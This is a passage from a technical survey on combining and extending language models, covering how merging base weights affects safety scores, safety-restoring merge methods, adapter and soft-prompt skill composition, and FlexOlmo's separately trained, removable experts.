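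The effect of mixing in base weights on safety depended on the test. Scores on WMDP, which measures hazardous knowledge and where lower is safer, barely changed across all the mixes, staying between 57.2% and 58.8% for Gemma and between 60.7% and 62.5% for Qwen2.5-7B. On ToxiGen, a toxicity test where higher is safer, most of the drop came from the first small addition of base weights. With λ at 0.9 (one tenth base weight), Gemma's score fell from 86.4 to 58.2 and Qwen's from 82.8 to 58.1. Gemma's base model scored 43.2, so that addition removed about two thirds of the gain from instruction tuning.

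Hu, Minixhofer and Collier argue that the risk is still limited because the base model is a "safety floor". Anyone can already download it, and in their view a blend of the two models is at least as safe as the base. Their results don't quite support this. Every Qwen mix scored below the Qwen base on ToxiGen, by between 1.0 and 2.5 points. On WMDP, all nine Gemma mixes and six of the nine Qwen mixes showed more hazardous knowledge than either parent. These gaps count against the safety-floor claim, though they are 2.6 points at most and may come from the same general gain in accuracy that made the merges attractive.

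The argument would have a problem even if every score stayed above the base model's. A base model follows instructions badly, which limits its usefulness for harm as well as for good. On IFEval, a test of following instructions, Gemma's base model met 19.4% of the requirements, the mix with λ at 0.9 met 76.2%, and the instruction-tuned model met 77.1%. That mix is nearly as useful as the instruction-tuned model but has a much lower ToxiGen score, a combination neither parent has. A company replacing its instruction-tuned model with the merge would also have to compare the two, because its customers now use the instruction-tuned model.

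None of this measures refusal directly. WMDP tests a model's knowledge, not whether it refuses requests. ToxiGen may also be a poor proxy for refusal. Gemma's base model and the three mixes nearest to it all scored exactly 43.2, which would be odd if the test scored freely written text. The identical scores would make sense if the test asked for a label on each statement and these models gave every statement the same label.

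### Repairs and what they require

Blending a model with a safer one can also restore safety. *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* (2025) merges a fine-tuned model with its weights from before fine-tuning, which reduces the loss of safety while improving performance on the task. The developer needs the earlier weights but no safety data. *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors to Achieve Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-Offs in LLMs* (Thakkar, 2024) presents MergeAlign, which blends a specialist model's task vector with an alignment vector. This method made medical and financial versions of Llama 3 safer with little or no drop in their scores in those fields.

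SafeMERGE, Djuhera and colleagues' method, changes only the layers that seem to need it. The developer must have the model's weights from before and after its alignment training, and must also fine-tune an adapter on examples of harmful requests with safe responses. For each layer, the method subtracts the unaligned weights from the aligned ones to find the directions in which alignment training moved that layer. It then projects the specialist's change ΔW_task onto those directions and calculates the cosine between the change and its projection. If the cosine is below a chosen threshold, the method replaces the layer's change with

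αΔW_task + (1 − α)ΔW_safe,

where ΔW_safe is the safety adapter's change and α sets the proportions. The other layers stay as they were.

Changing selected layers reduced the share of harmful answers from the Llama-2 mathematics model from 27.8% to 7.5%, while accuracy fell only from 27.4% to 27.0%. On a medical version of the same model, harmful answers fell from 12.5% to 8.1%, and accuracy stayed at about 72%. RESTA, an alternative method, left fewer harmful answers in the medical model (5.8%) but cut its accuracy to 57.1%.

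These experiments repaired one fine-tuned model at a time, so they don't show what would happen if several specialist models were merged. They measured harmful answers and accuracy on mathematics or medical questions, and a model that had begun to refuse other harmless requests could still do well on both. Refusing plainly worded harmful requests also doesn't show that a model can resist deliberate attack.

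Roy and colleagues' AlignMerge is meant for several specialists and requires more preparation. The developer needs an aligned model to start from, a set of safety prompts, and a numerical alignment score with a minimum target. The method then searches for a merged model that keeps three penalties low.

The first penalty grows with the merged model's distance from the specialists, which helps preserve their skills. The second grows when the merge changes weights in directions that affect the model's behaviour on the safety prompts. If one direction has a sensitivity of 4 and another has 0, a change of 0.5 adds 4 × 0.5² = 1 to the penalty in the first direction and nothing in the second, so the search adds new skills where they disturb safety least. The third penalty applies only when the merged model scores below the target. If the aligned model scores 0.90 and the developer asks for 95% of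 that, the target is 0.855. A merge that scores 0.87 receives no penalty, and one that scores 0.84 receives a penalty of (0.855 − 0.84)², or 0.000225.

With Llama-3 8B, the rate of toxic outputs was 8.3%, compared with 22.7% for plain averaging, and scores for reasoning and following instructions stayed close to the specialists'. Removing the second penalty raised the rate to 14.7%, and removing the third raised it to 13.9%. Roy and colleagues also compare the method with its rivals on an alignment score, but this evidence is weaker because the method is designed to keep that score high, which gives it an advantage.

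They also describe two of those rivals differently from the original papers. They say SafeMERGE takes each layer whole from either the specialist or the safe model, whereas Djuhera and colleagues blend the two. They attribute MergeAlign to Hammoud and colleagues and describe it as tuning a merge on synthetic safety data, whereas the original method blends two vectors. If they tested the versions they describe, their results are weak evidence about the original methods.

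AlignMerge's penalty makes a low alignment score less likely but doesn't rule it out, although Roy and colleagues call alignment a "hard geometric invariant" of their merges. In the Llama-3 experiment, AlignMerge missed the alignment target in 3.2% of cases, compared with 27.6% for plain averaging. The method also estimates which directions matter from a particular set of safety prompts, so refusing harmful requests unlike those prompts may depend on directions it left unprotected.

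## Using two separately learned skills in one pass

To handle a disputed charge, the model must first use its billing skill to calculate the overcharge, then use its refund skill to apply the refund rules to that amount.

Researchers have used adapters and soft prompts to test whether models can combine two separately learned skills, on simple tasks where each step has one right answer. Models that could do A and B separately mostly failed to do A and then B in one pass. They did much better when they wrote down the result of A first.

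### A question that needs two adapters

In *Position*, a paper urging researchers to pause work on new ways of recycling adapters, Chen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) invented people and places so that no base model could have already learned the facts. They trained one adapter on who is married to whom (e.g. Narik's spouse is Frosk) and another on where people were born (e.g. Frosk was born in Zint). The combined model then had to answer "Which city is listed as Narik's spouse's birthplace?" The answer, Zint, requires one fact from each adapter, and the question doesn't name Frosk, the person who links them.

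The test had 100 such chains, with 50 wordings of each question. The researchers kept two of those wordings for the final test. A second version used invented people and real cities. A third put famous people and real cities in false combinations. For example, Barack Obama was married to Madonna, and she came from Mumbai. The six base models had between 3 billion and 70 billion weights.

Chen and colleagues focused on two data-free ways to combine adapters, Uniform and Arrow. Uniform averages the adapters, while Arrow sets their proportions as the model runs. Arrow uses each adapter's weights to find the main direction in which the adapter acts, then gives a larger share to the adapters whose direction best matches what the model is processing.

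With only the spouse and birthplace adapters, accuracy stayed below 10% for every model, dataset and method, even with a prompt for step-by-step reasoning. The researchers then added a third adapter, trained directly on the two-hop questions. On the famous names, Arrow reached 100% with four of the six models. Averaging the three adapters gave only 10.8% to 56.9%, presumably because it diluted the third, which contained the answers. Arrow could therefore select an adapter that already contained the answer, but neither method could combine two adapters to produce it.

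A single adapter trained on both sets of facts scored at most 10.9% on the two-hop questions, so splitting the facts between adapters wasn't the only problem. Facts learned in fine-tuning seem hard to chain even when they are stored in the same weights. Earlier work cited by Chen and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning did help after full fine-tuning, so the difficulty may be greater with adapters.

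### Why adding two facts doesn't chain them

Chen and colleagues also give a mathematical argument about a much simpler model than the ones they tested. This model has a single layer, and training changes only its last matrix, W. The model turns a prompt into a vector h and computes Wh, a list of scores with one entry for each person or place. Its answer is the person or place with the highest score.

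Suppose an adapter has to change the model's answer to "Narik, spouse" from some old name to Frosk. The smallest change of rank 1 that does so is

ΔW = (e_Frosk − e_old)hᵀ / ‖h‖²,

where h is the vector for that prompt and e_Frosk is a list with a 1 in Frosk's place and 0 everywhere else. Multiplying ΔW by h gives exactly e_Frosk − e_old, which takes one point from the old name and gives it to Frosk. For a different prompt with vector g, the adapter makes the same change multiplied by (h·g)/‖h‖², a measure of how far the two prompts overlap.

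The prompt "Narik, spouse, birthplace" overlaps with what each adapter learned, so adding both adapters changes the scores by

a(e_Frosk − e_old spouse) + b(e_Zint − e_old place).

If a is 0.6 and b is 0.5, Frosk gains more than Zint, so the model may give a person's name in answer to a question about a city. The right answer needs only the second term.

Turning up the birthplace adapter until Zint scores highest works only while the adapters hold a single couple. Suppose they also hold Olan, who is married to Perrin, who was born in Tavik. The two-hop questions name neither Frosk nor Perrin, so the birthplace adapter responds only to the word "birthplace". It raises the scores of Zint and Tavik by the same amount whether the question is about Narik or Olan. Chen and colleagues extend the argument to weighted averages, Arrow and larger collections of adapters, since all of these still produce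 a weighted mixture of the same terms.

The argument explains the failure clearly, but it proves little about large models. A one-layer model has no later layer in which to look up Frosk's birthplace after finding Frosk. It can answer a two-hop question only if W already stores that answer, so it could hardly have chained the facts however the adapters were combined. A large model has dozens of layers and might do the two lookups in sequence. That needs to be tested, and the low scores with the 70-billion-weight model suggest that depth alone isn't enough.

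### Teaching both adapters the same method

Chen and colleagues got the adapters to work together by training each one on both its own facts and a "bridge", a set of examples about other people. The bridge included two-hop questions with solutions written as two simpler questions and their answers. In one example, the first question is who Narik's spouse is (Frosk), and the second is where Frosk comes from (Zint). The table shows Arrow's results on the famous names after this training. For those names, the bridge used only invented people.

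| Extra training examples | Given to | Lowest and highest accuracy among six models |
|---|---|---|
| None | Neither adapter | 1.0% to 8.8% |
| Single facts, and two-hop answers without steps | Both adapters | 1.0% to 11.8% |
| Single facts, and two-hop answers with steps | Both adapters | 73.5% to 95.1% |
| Single facts, and two-hop answers with steps | Spouse adapter only | 8.8% to 12.7% |
| Single facts, and two-hop answers with steps | Birthplace adapter only | 10.8% to 35.3% |
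| Two-hop answers with steps, but no single facts | Both adapters | 40.2% to 87.3% |
| Single facts, and stepwise answers for other pairs of relations | Both adapters | 43.1% to 92.2% |

The written steps made the difference because once the model has written "Frosk", its text contains the name that the birthplace adapter learned about, and the next step is an ordinary one-fact question. The last row shows that the examples needn't cover the exact combination in the test. Those adapters were trained on solutions about where someone's spouse studies and where someone's child was born, and they scored at least 81.6% with every model but the smallest.

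Averaging hardly benefited, reaching at most 14.7% with the full bridge. Arrow probably did better because it can favour the spouse adapter for one step and the birthplace adapter for the next, while an average stays the same throughout. Familiar names also mattered. When the bridge used famous people and the test used invented ones, Arrow's accuracy ranged from 5.1% to 64.7%.

A developer therefore has to plan for the combination when training the adapters. Adding more adapters didn't help much. Chen and colleagues combined ten, five trained on single relations and five on pairs of relations, and tested them on a pair that none had learned. The best result was 21.1%, with the largest model. Fitting the mixing proportions to real examples didn't solve the problem either. CAT, which tuned them on half of the two-hop questions, answered 21% of the other half correctly, compared with about 3%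 to 4% for averaging, Arrow and TIES on the same model.

### Longer word problems

Chen and colleagues tried the same idea on school-level mathematics. They trained one adapter on ordinary word problems and another on versions with one extra clause, and tested on 100 problems with two extra clauses. In their example about a per-minute price, the first extra clause changes the price after 25 minutes and the second adds a conditional discount.

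Combining the adapters raised a small general model's score from 5% to 10% at best. For the two models specialised in mathematics, even the best combination lowered the smaller model's score from 47% to 24% and the larger model's from 68% to 34%.

Chen and colleagues suggest that the adapters, which had learned from solutions in plain English, suppressed the mathematics models' habit of solving problems with code. The smaller mathematics model used code in 12% of its answers before the adapters were added and in none afterwards. That can't be the full explanation, because accuracy fell by about twice those 12 percentage points. Calculation errors rose from 29% to 56% of answers, so the adapters seem to have damaged the arithmetic as well.

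Next, the researchers retrained the adapters on solutions written in reusable Python code and reported modest improvements. But only one of the eight combinations they tried beat its base model under the same prompt, scoring 20% against 18%. GPT-4o had also written the code templates from problems of all three lengths, including the length in the test, so this method works only if the developer knows in advance what the combined model will have to do.

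The journal version, *When Does LoRA Reuse Work?* (Chen, Hoang and colleagues, 2026), adds tests on code generation and on history and geography questions. It drops the call for a pause from the title and puts more weight on the successes. It concludes that reuse can work when the adapters' training sets share solution templates, such as a pattern of reasoning or reusable code, and that reuse relies more on matching these patterns than on logically combining what the adapters have learned.

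Chen and colleagues trained all these adapters themselves. *The Appeal and Reality of Recycling LoRAs with Adaptive Merging* (2026) notes that earlier studies of adapter reuse apparently all trained their own too, rather than using ones that users had uploaded. Adapters from a public hub are less likely to share a template, so a company that downloads one will probably see less benefit than the bridge results suggest.

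### Soft prompts for digits and records

The two-hop test mixes two difficulties, recalling new facts and chaining them. *When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) uses tasks that require almost no recall. It trains each skill as a soft prompt of 20 vectors and keeps the model frozen. A language model turns each piece of text into a vector before processing it, and a soft prompt is a short block of vectors that training adjusts directly, so they don't correspond to actual words.

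Six of the skills transform strings of digits. Given 26647378, the shift-left skill moves the first digit to the end, which gives 66473782. The pair-swapping skill then reverses the digits within each pair (66, 47, 37, 82 become 66, 74, 73, 28), which gives 66747328. In the one-call test, the model receives both blocks followed by the original digits and must produce the final string directly. In the two-call test, it receives the first block with the original digits, then the second block with its answer from the first call.

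Another six skills edit a short record containing a name, a city and a total. One puts the surname first, and another adds 5 to the total for shipping. The order matters for some pairs. Adding 5 to a total of 12 and then doubling it gives 34, while doubling first gives 29.

The researchers always supplied the right skills in the right order, so the model never had to plan. They trained each skill three times on different sets of examples and tested 27 ordered pairs of digit skills and up to 30 pairs of record edits. The table gives average accuracy over the pairs.

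| Task and model | One call | Two calls |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, Qwen2.5-0.5B | 6.4% | 100.0% |
| Digits, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.3% | 99.9% |
| Digits, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.9% | 88.2% |
| Digits, Gemma-3-1B | 2.7% | 100.0% |
| Records, Qwen2.5-0.5B | 7.6% | 100.0% |
| Records, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.1% | 100.0% |
| Records, Qwen2.5-7B | 2.0% | 99.0% |

The 88.2% is low mainly because one skill failed to train properly in one of the three rounds. Without that round, the figure rises to 98.1%.

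For the digit skills on the 7B model, excluding the faulty round, multiplying the two skills' separate success rates gives an average of 98.7%, almost the same as the two-call result. Testing the skills separately therefore predicted the pair's performance in two calls very well, but it predicted almost nothing about performance in one call, since every digit skill scored 100% alone on the smallest model.

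A few pairs of skills did work in one call. On the smallest model, replacing odd digits with 0 and even digits with 1 and then shifting right succeeded 69.3% of the time. But the failures had no common pattern that would let a developer predict them. With digits, the model was more likely to apply only the later skill than only the earlier one, though most wrong answers matched neither. With records, the earlier edit appeared more often, in 60.3% to 71.5% of the outputs, compared with 10.1% to 30.2% for the later one.

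### When separately learned skills did combine

The same digit skills combined well with simpler operations that the base models had already learned. There were seven of these, such as sorting digits or adding 1 to each digit, and each new skill was then trained alongside six of them. When a single call combined a new skill with one of those six, median accuracy was 100% in both orders on every model. The models can therefore carry out two operations in one pass, but they failed when both operations were new and had never been trained together.

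Berthon, Astorga and van der Schaar (2026) had reached a more hopeful conclusion in *Skill Neologisms*, using the method on which the digit experiment is based. They treat each block of vectors as a new word in the model's vocabulary and put it where the name of the skill would go. Some ordinary words already seem to work this way. Several models completed a logical operation on bits more accurately when the prompt included its name, "XOR", than when the prompt described it. The name of a rarer operation, "XNOR", didn't help.

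Training each block on examples that mixed its skill with others the model already had helped it combine with unfamiliar operations. On two-operation tasks that included an operation absent from the skill's training, a block for inverting odd and even digits averaged 36% when trained alone and 85% when trained in combinations of up to three. For shifting right, the averages were 46% and 72%. Blocks longer than about 20 vectors combined less well with unfamiliar operations. Adapters trained on the same data did worst on these combinations.

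Berthon and colleagues then used the two new blocks together, though they had been trained separately. At every length of digit string, the pair outperformed the same model working from examples in its prompt. This is evidence that skills can be combined without joint training, but not that the combination is reliable. *When Skills Fail to Compose* estimates from their graph that accuracy fell from about 57% for two digits to about 21% for eight.

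Its researchers also repeated the experiment and got overall scores between 27.4% and 49.4%, in line with the original. Berthon and colleagues had reported both orders together because shifting and inverting give the same result in either order. When the repeat scored the orders separately, accuracy was 12.5% to 13.6% with the shift first and 44.0% to 89.8% with the inversion first. The two papers therefore have consistent data and differ mostly in their criteria for success. A developer who checks only the pooled average could deploy the order that fails about 87% of the time.

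Berthon and colleagues also tested ordinary language, training separate blocks for two forms of argument, modus ponens and statistical syllogism. They then asked a 3-billion-weight Llama model for short texts that used both. By GPT-5's grading of responses to 50 requests, the two blocks together achieved high accuracy on both skills. An adapter or a conventional soft prompt trained on one form didn't produce the other. The researchers didn't try adding the two adapters together, so the test doesn't show that blocks combine better than adapters.

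This task is also easier than "A, then B", because a text can contain two forms of argument side by side without either having to work on the other's result. Components often combine well under those conditions. Lorandi and Belz (2026), in *Output Composability of QLoRA PEFT Modules for Plug-and-Play Attribute-Controlled Text Generation*, found that summing the outputs of separately trained modules matched or beat the other methods they tried for controlling attributes of a text. For sentiment, three modules together did 2 percentage points better on average than the sentiment module alone. Combining skills is therefore more likely to work for a company that wants its refund messages to be both polite and brief than for one whose refund depends on a figure from another skill.

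### Replacing one component with its equal

New skills combine with practised operations but not with each other, possibly because any unfamiliar material in the prompt disrupts the new skills. Shifting the digits 20 positions further from a skill's block, with nothing in between, removed most of the skill's effect in 63 of 66 cases. The researchers therefore retrained the digit skills with random vectors or neutral text in some of the prompts. On the smallest model, this made every skill robust to such filler, and each still scored 100% alone, but the median accuracy for pairs was 0.3%.

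The size of the second block alone did not explain the damage on two of the four models, where random vectors of the same number and length did far less damage than a trained block. On the other two, the random vectors often did damage of their own. The operation did not cause the damage either. The researchers trained a new block to reverse digits, which the base model could already do, and the block was nearly perfect alone. The digit skills almost always survived when the familiar reversing operation followed them, but they mostly disappeared in 16 of 18 cases when the new block followed them.

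They then trained each skill alongside some of its future partners, keeping the partners' vectors frozen. With those same partners, median accuracy in one call rose to 98.0% on Qwen2.5-0.5B and 95.3% on Qwen2.5-1.5B. It was 0% with operations left out of this training. They also tested replacing each familiar partner with another block for the same operation. Every replacement scored at least 90% alone, but median accuracy fell to 12.7% on the smaller model and 0.5% on the larger.

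The replacements were about as similar to the originals as separately trained components can be, since they shared a training recipe and starting vectors and differed only in which training examples the program had drawn. The skills had apparently adapted to particular blocks of vectors, not to the operations those blocks perform. The researchers added this test after seeing earlier results, and it covers only two small models from one family, so other kinds of component may behave differently. If the result holds more widely, a company that replaced its refund component with a newer one would have to retest every component that had trained alongside the old one, even if the old and new versions had equal test scores.

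The cause of the failures remains unknown. Copying a model's internal activations from a working prompt into a failing one raised accuracy by at least 10 points in 19 of 30 cases on the three smaller models. But the place where copying worked varied by case, and the researchers found no single site or small group of attention heads that explained the failures.

### Repairing a failing pair

If a pair fails, a developer can train one of its blocks further on examples of the combined task. The researchers tried this with eight examples per pair. Median accuracy on the combination rose to between 4.0% and 52.3%, depending on the model and training round, but the edited skill largely stopped working alone, with median accuracy of 1.2% to 23.0%. A developer who tested only the combination would not notice this loss.

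Rehearsal, which adds the skill's original task to the training, prevented most of this damage. The edited skill kept a median of 88.9% to 98.9%, and accuracy on the combination was 6.3% to 70.0%. Rehearsal used twice as many examples, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the extra data. Even with rehearsal, editing the earlier skill of a pair lowered its accuracy by a median of 9.1 to 31.7 points when an operation that does nothing came after it.

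With more examples, up to 64 per pair, rehearsed edits to the later skill reached at least 90% accuracy on 72 of 81 pairs across the three smaller models. But the repairs didn't carry over to other pairs. On the smallest model, the researchers repaired a skill with several partners, using 256 examples for each, then tested it with a partner they had left out. Accuracy was 90.4% on the trained pairs and 10.4% with the new partner, compared with 5.7% before any repair.

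A library of 20 skills has 380 ordered pairs. If each pair needed its own 64 examples, the developer would have to collect 24,320 examples and then check that no repair had undone another. Each repair would also be further training, which extension without retraining was meant to avoid.

### Written documents instead of vectors

The researchers compared soft prompts with plain text on the record edits. For each skill, they wrote a short document with a procedure and two worked examples, and put the two relevant documents in the prompt. On the 7B model, the documents averaged 70.2% accuracy in one call, compared with 2.0% for soft prompts and 86.9% for documents in two calls.

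Documents worked best when the edits didn't depend on each other. When one edit changed the name and the other changed the total, making both in one call came within 10 points of using two calls for 16 of 18 pairs. When both edits changed the total, so that the second calculation needed the first one's result, one call trailed two calls by 62.7 points on average. Giving the model all six documents instead of the two it needed cut accuracy on the independent edits from about 90% to between 40.6% and 62.1%. The two smaller models gained less from documents.

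The documents also gave the model more information, so the comparison doesn't prove that text combines better than vectors. Without the worked examples, accuracy on the independent edits fell from 91.7% to 49.1%. Questions about agents that use longer written skills need separate evidence.

### Running the skills one at a time

Two calls give the model more computation and a written intermediate result, and the experiment doesn't separate these effects. Two calls also give each skill a prompt like those in its training, with no other new block nearby. The absence of another block may account for much of the improvement, since an extra one easily upset these skills. Chen and colleagues' bridge offers some evidence that writing itself matters, because their adapters stayed together in one model throughout and succeeded only after learning to write out the steps. But that training also taught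 the adapters a shared format, which may have contributed to their success.

The overhead was moderate. A digit task used 58 prompt tokens over two calls instead of 49 in one, and took 1.61 to 2.06 times as long to run. Longer chains would need a call for every step, and mistakes in one call would carry over to the next. A person or program must also choose the skills and their order, which the researchers did themselves.

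The soft-prompt tests of "A, then B" all used synthetic tasks and models with at most 7 billion weights, and none let the model reason in writing before it answered. Much larger models that do so might handle many such pairs in a single call by producing the intermediate result first. Developers would still have to test each combination, whereas with separate calls they could rely on tests of the separate skills, provided that each skill's output resembles the inputs on which the next one was tested. The telephone company could use one call to find the overcharge and another to apply the refund rules, with ordinary software checking the amount in between.

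## Adding new data through separate experts and searchable stores

A telephone company may have no refund component to reuse, only data such as its refund rules and several years of past cases. It can train a separate module on that data and add the module to its existing model, or it can keep the data as text in a searchable store. Either way, the existing weights can stay unchanged, so the company should also be able to remove the data later.

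Some owners of useful text, such as hospitals and banks, can't share it with a model developer. *FLEXOLMO* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025), from the Allen Institute for AI, describes a language model designed for this situation. Each owner trains a module privately, and the developer combines the modules without seeing the text.

### Experts and routers

A language model splits text into tokens, pieces about the size of a short word, and passes a vector for each token through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward network then processes each token's vector separately. In a mixture of experts, each layer has several feed-forward networks side by side, called experts, and a small router that chooses among them.

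The router holds one row of numbers for each expert. It multiplies each row by the token's vector x to get a score, selects the k experts with the highest scores, and combines their outputs:

y = Σ gᵢ(x) Mᵢ(x), summed over the selected experts.

Here Mᵢ(x) is the output of expert i, and gᵢ(x) is its share, which grows with its score. The router selects experts separately for every token in every layer, so one question about a bill may pass through many different combinations of experts.

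Developers normally train the experts and the router together on all the data, which is impossible if the owners can't pool it.

### Training experts separately

FlexOlmo replaces joint training with the following steps:

1. The developer trains a public model with 7 billion weights on a trillion tokens of public web text and gives every data owner a copy.
2. Each owner builds a mixture of two experts, both copied from the public model's feed-forward networks. The owner freezes one copy, together with the attention layers and everything else from the public model, and trains the other copy and its router row on 50 billion tokens drawn from the owner's own data.
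3. The owner sends back the trained expert and its router row, but no text.
4. The developer places all the experts side by side in each layer and stacks their rows to form one router. This step involves no training.

Because the public model is frozen, every new expert is trained alongside the same public expert and attention layers, which keeps the experts from drifting too far apart.

The router rows need a common reference too. Each owner initializes its row as the average of 1,000 document vectors, which an existing embedding model computes from samples of the owner's text. Training then adjusts this row against the public expert's frozen row, so all the new rows produce scores on roughly the same scale. But the news and mathematics rows are not compared with each other until the developer joins them, so the router may send some tokens to the wrong expert.

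To reduce this problem, Shi and colleagues add a negative number, or bias, to each new expert's score so that the expert is used only for tokens that clearly suit it. Suppose the public expert scores 2.0 on a token and the news expert scores 2.3. A bias of −0.5 lowers the news expert's score to 1.8, so the public expert ranks higher.

The developer can also tune the joined router. Each owner first trains a small classifier to tell private documents from public ones, then uses it to pick the public documents most similar to the private set. The developer then adjusts all the router rows on a total of 5 billion tokens from these documents and general public text, without changing the experts.

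Joining the experts requires no weight updates, but each one takes a great deal of training. The smallest of the seven data sets in the experiment held 9.9 billion tokens, far more than any telephone company's refund rules would contain.

### How well the joined model performs

The researchers acted as the data owners. They first combined the public expert with experts for mathematics, code and educational text, and tested the result on 24 tasks. The table compares the average score with the scores for mathematics and code.

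| Model | Average | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public model | 36.9 | 8.1 | 1.0 |
| Mathematics expert alone | 42.5 | 50.4 | 18.1 |
| Code expert alone | 27.5 | 6.0 | 22.4 |
| Educational text expert alone | 37.2 | 13.1 | 4.3 |
| Weighted average of the models' weights | 42.2 | 18.5 | 14.8 |
| Weighted average of the models' predictions | 43.4 | 21.2 | 22.3 |
| FlexOlmo without router tuning | 46.7 | 51.5 | 18.2 |
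| FlexOlmo with router tuning | 47.8 | 50.7 | 17.3 |
| Joint training, same computation, half the data | 46.3 | 49.4 | 22.2 |
| Joint training, all the data, twice the computation | 51.5 | 53.4 | 27.0 |

FlexOlmo kept all of the mathematics expert's skill but less of the code expert's. Weight averaging lost most of the mathematics skill. FlexOlmo also did slightly better than a jointly trained mixture that used the same amount of computation. Joint training on all the data scored 3.7 points higher than FlexOlmo but used twice the computation.

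The anchor accounts for most of the gain. Without coordinated training, the average was 38.8, barely above the public model's. Leaving out only the bias lowered the average by 0.9 points.

In a larger test with all seven private sets and 31 tasks, the average score rose from 42.4 for the public model to 51.3 without router tuning and 52.4 with it. Averaging the predictions of the two most suitable models for each question gave 47.6. Shi and colleagues report an overall gain of 41% over the public model, which is hard to reconcile with their average scores, since these rose by 30% in the smaller test and 24% in the larger one.

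### What new experts do to old cases

The joined model still has all the public model's weights, but its router now has more experts to choose from. Suppose the router selects two experts per token and, for a token in a billing question, scores a billing expert 3 and the public expert 2. The usual exponential formula gives them shares of 73% and 27%. The company then adds a refund expert, which scores 2.5 on the same token. It replaces the public expert and takes 38%, leaving 62% for the billing expert. The answer to the billing question may change as a result, even though the billing expert is the same as before.

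Something like this may have happened in the larger test. On five question-answering tasks, the public model scored 58.8, while the model with all seven new experts scored 53.2 before router tuning and 59.8 after it. In the smaller test, the model with only three new experts scored 58.6 on the same tasks without router tuning.

Later work supports the concern. In *FlexMoRE*, Pirchert, Nielsen and colleagues (2026) retested the six publicly available experts on six groups of mostly general tests. Combining the public expert with only the mathematics expert gave an average score of 47.8. Combining it with all six gave 44.7 with two experts active per token, 45.5 with four and 41.3 with all seven. A user with general questions would therefore have been better off adding only the mathematics expert than all six, though the tests didn't cover writing news, poems or code, where the other experts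 would have helped most.

Pirchert and colleagues also compressed the experts by keeping only the main directions in which each differed from the public expert, much as an adapter does. The best compressed mixture averaged 47.2 with less than a third of the weights. Compression may help because smaller changes interfere less with each other, as in cautious weight merging.

The benefit of routing also depends on the data. Jiang, Chen and Pan (2026), in *MetaMoE*, applied FlexOlmo's method to other models. The method reached 92.9% accuracy on photographs of pets, photographs of flowers and satellite images, compared with 74.2% for weight averaging. With Llama 3.1 8B, it reached 77.5% on three sets of commonsense questions, compared with 80.5% for averaging. Routing probably matters more when the domains are easy to tell apart and the experts differ greatly. The tests also did not quite reproduce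 the original method, since they used adapters and only one active expert per token.

Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026), including members of the FlexOlmo team, then tried to add behaviour as well as knowledge. In *Train Separately, Merge Together*, they started with a model that could already chat and follow instructions, and added experts for mathematics, code, tool use and safety one at a time. FlexOlmo's rule of freezing everything outside the expert failed here. A tool-use expert trained that way scored 20.3 on tool use, compared with 46.4 when the researchers also trained the layers that read and produce tokens. Tool use involves special tokens that the original model had never learned. The researchers therefore unfroze some or all of the shared layers during training, averaged the resulting versions of those layers, and trained a new router on examples from every domain.

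The table shows how the scores changed as they added experts.

| Experts added so far | Chat | Mathematics | Code | Tool use | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.9 | 23.6 | 11.8 | 25.3 | 51.3 |
| Mathematics | 43.4 | 57.9 | 20.2 | 21.0 | 69.5 |
| Mathematics and code | 38.5 | 58.5 | 48.1 | 19.9 | 72.4 |
| Mathematics, code and tool use | 40.6 | 56.5 | 48.3 | 45.8 | 74.9 |
| All four | 38.7 | 56.2 | 49.9 | 45.6 | 94.0 |

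Skills from an added expert mostly survived later additions, so Morrison and colleagues report no degradation to existing domains. But chat performance, which was already good in the original model, fell by about ten points, even though one of the experts was a frozen copy of that model's feed-forward networks. Retraining on everything hurt chat less, leaving the score at 43.2.

Replacing an expert worked better than replacing a soft prompt. A newer code expert raised the code score by 16.5 points, and no other score fell by more than 0.5. The researchers retrained the router after replacing the expert, which may explain the difference.

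### Removing an expert

The operator withdraws an owner's data from FlexOlmo by deleting that owner's expert from every layer, along with its router row. When Shi and colleagues removed the news expert, the model got worse at writing news, but its performance on unrelated tasks hardly changed.

Deleting an expert restores the earlier model exactly if the router never received the optional tuning, because the withdrawn data didn't influence any of the remaining weights. Tuning adjusts every row of the router while tokens can still be sent to the withdrawn expert, and some of the documents used for tuning came from a classifier trained on the owner's private text. Deleting the expert doesn't undo those adjustments. They may be slight, but an operator who promises exact removal has to keep the untuned rows or tune again without that owner. The untuned model averaged 1.1 points less in both of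 the main tests, so exact removal lowers scores by roughly that much.

Even exact removal of one owner's data does not remove the influence of copies held by other owners. The researchers built data sets that did not overlap, but two real owners might hold the same document. Deleting one owner's expert would then leave what the other owner's expert had learned from it.

An operator also cannot work out how deleting an expert will affect answers from the router's records alone. *When Compression Scores Cannot Decide* (2026) examined deletions in OLMoE, a mixture that uses 8 of 64 experts per token. For a given input to a layer, the stored scores show exactly which experts the router will choose after a deletion. But the deletion changes the layer's output, which changes the input to every later layer, so the operator still has to run the reduced model.

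An owner may also worry that others could extract its data while the expert is in use. Shi and colleagues took 10,000 documents from the mathematics set, gave the model the first 32 tokens of each, and sampled ten continuations. They counted a document as extracted if any continuation was at least 90% similar to the original. The extraction rate was 0.7% for FlexOlmo with the mathematics expert and 1.6% for the mathematics expert's model alone. The rate was 0.1% even for a public model that had not been trained on the set, because some openings have only one likely continuation.

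They suggest that these rates are probably an upper bound, because mathematics was their smallest private set and the expert saw it about three times. By their own count, though, the Reddit set was half as large. They recommend that owners of sensitive text use differentially private training, which formally limits how much any single document can affect the weights. Jiang and colleagues add that the router row reveals the average embedding of the private documents. The starting row does, but the owner's training then changes it. Jiang and colleagues' own method mixes public documents into the average, but it also trains all the experts jointly at the end, so deleting an expert no longer exactly removes its data's influence. The same problem affects Morrison and colleagues' model, whose averaged layers retain some influence from every expert that changed them.

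Removal is much harder if the shared weights have already learned the material. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) tried to move hazardous knowledge out of finished models and into new experts that a developer could delete before release. Some of the knowledge stayed in the original experts and attention layers, so they needed a clean-up step after the deletion. With Qwen3.5, accuracy on questions about hazardous biology fell from 83.2% to 32.4%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. After ordinary fine-tuning, it rose to 42.8%, compared with a rise from 44.1% to 78.3% for the best rival method. FlexOlmo avoids most of this difficulty because the private data never enters the shared weights.

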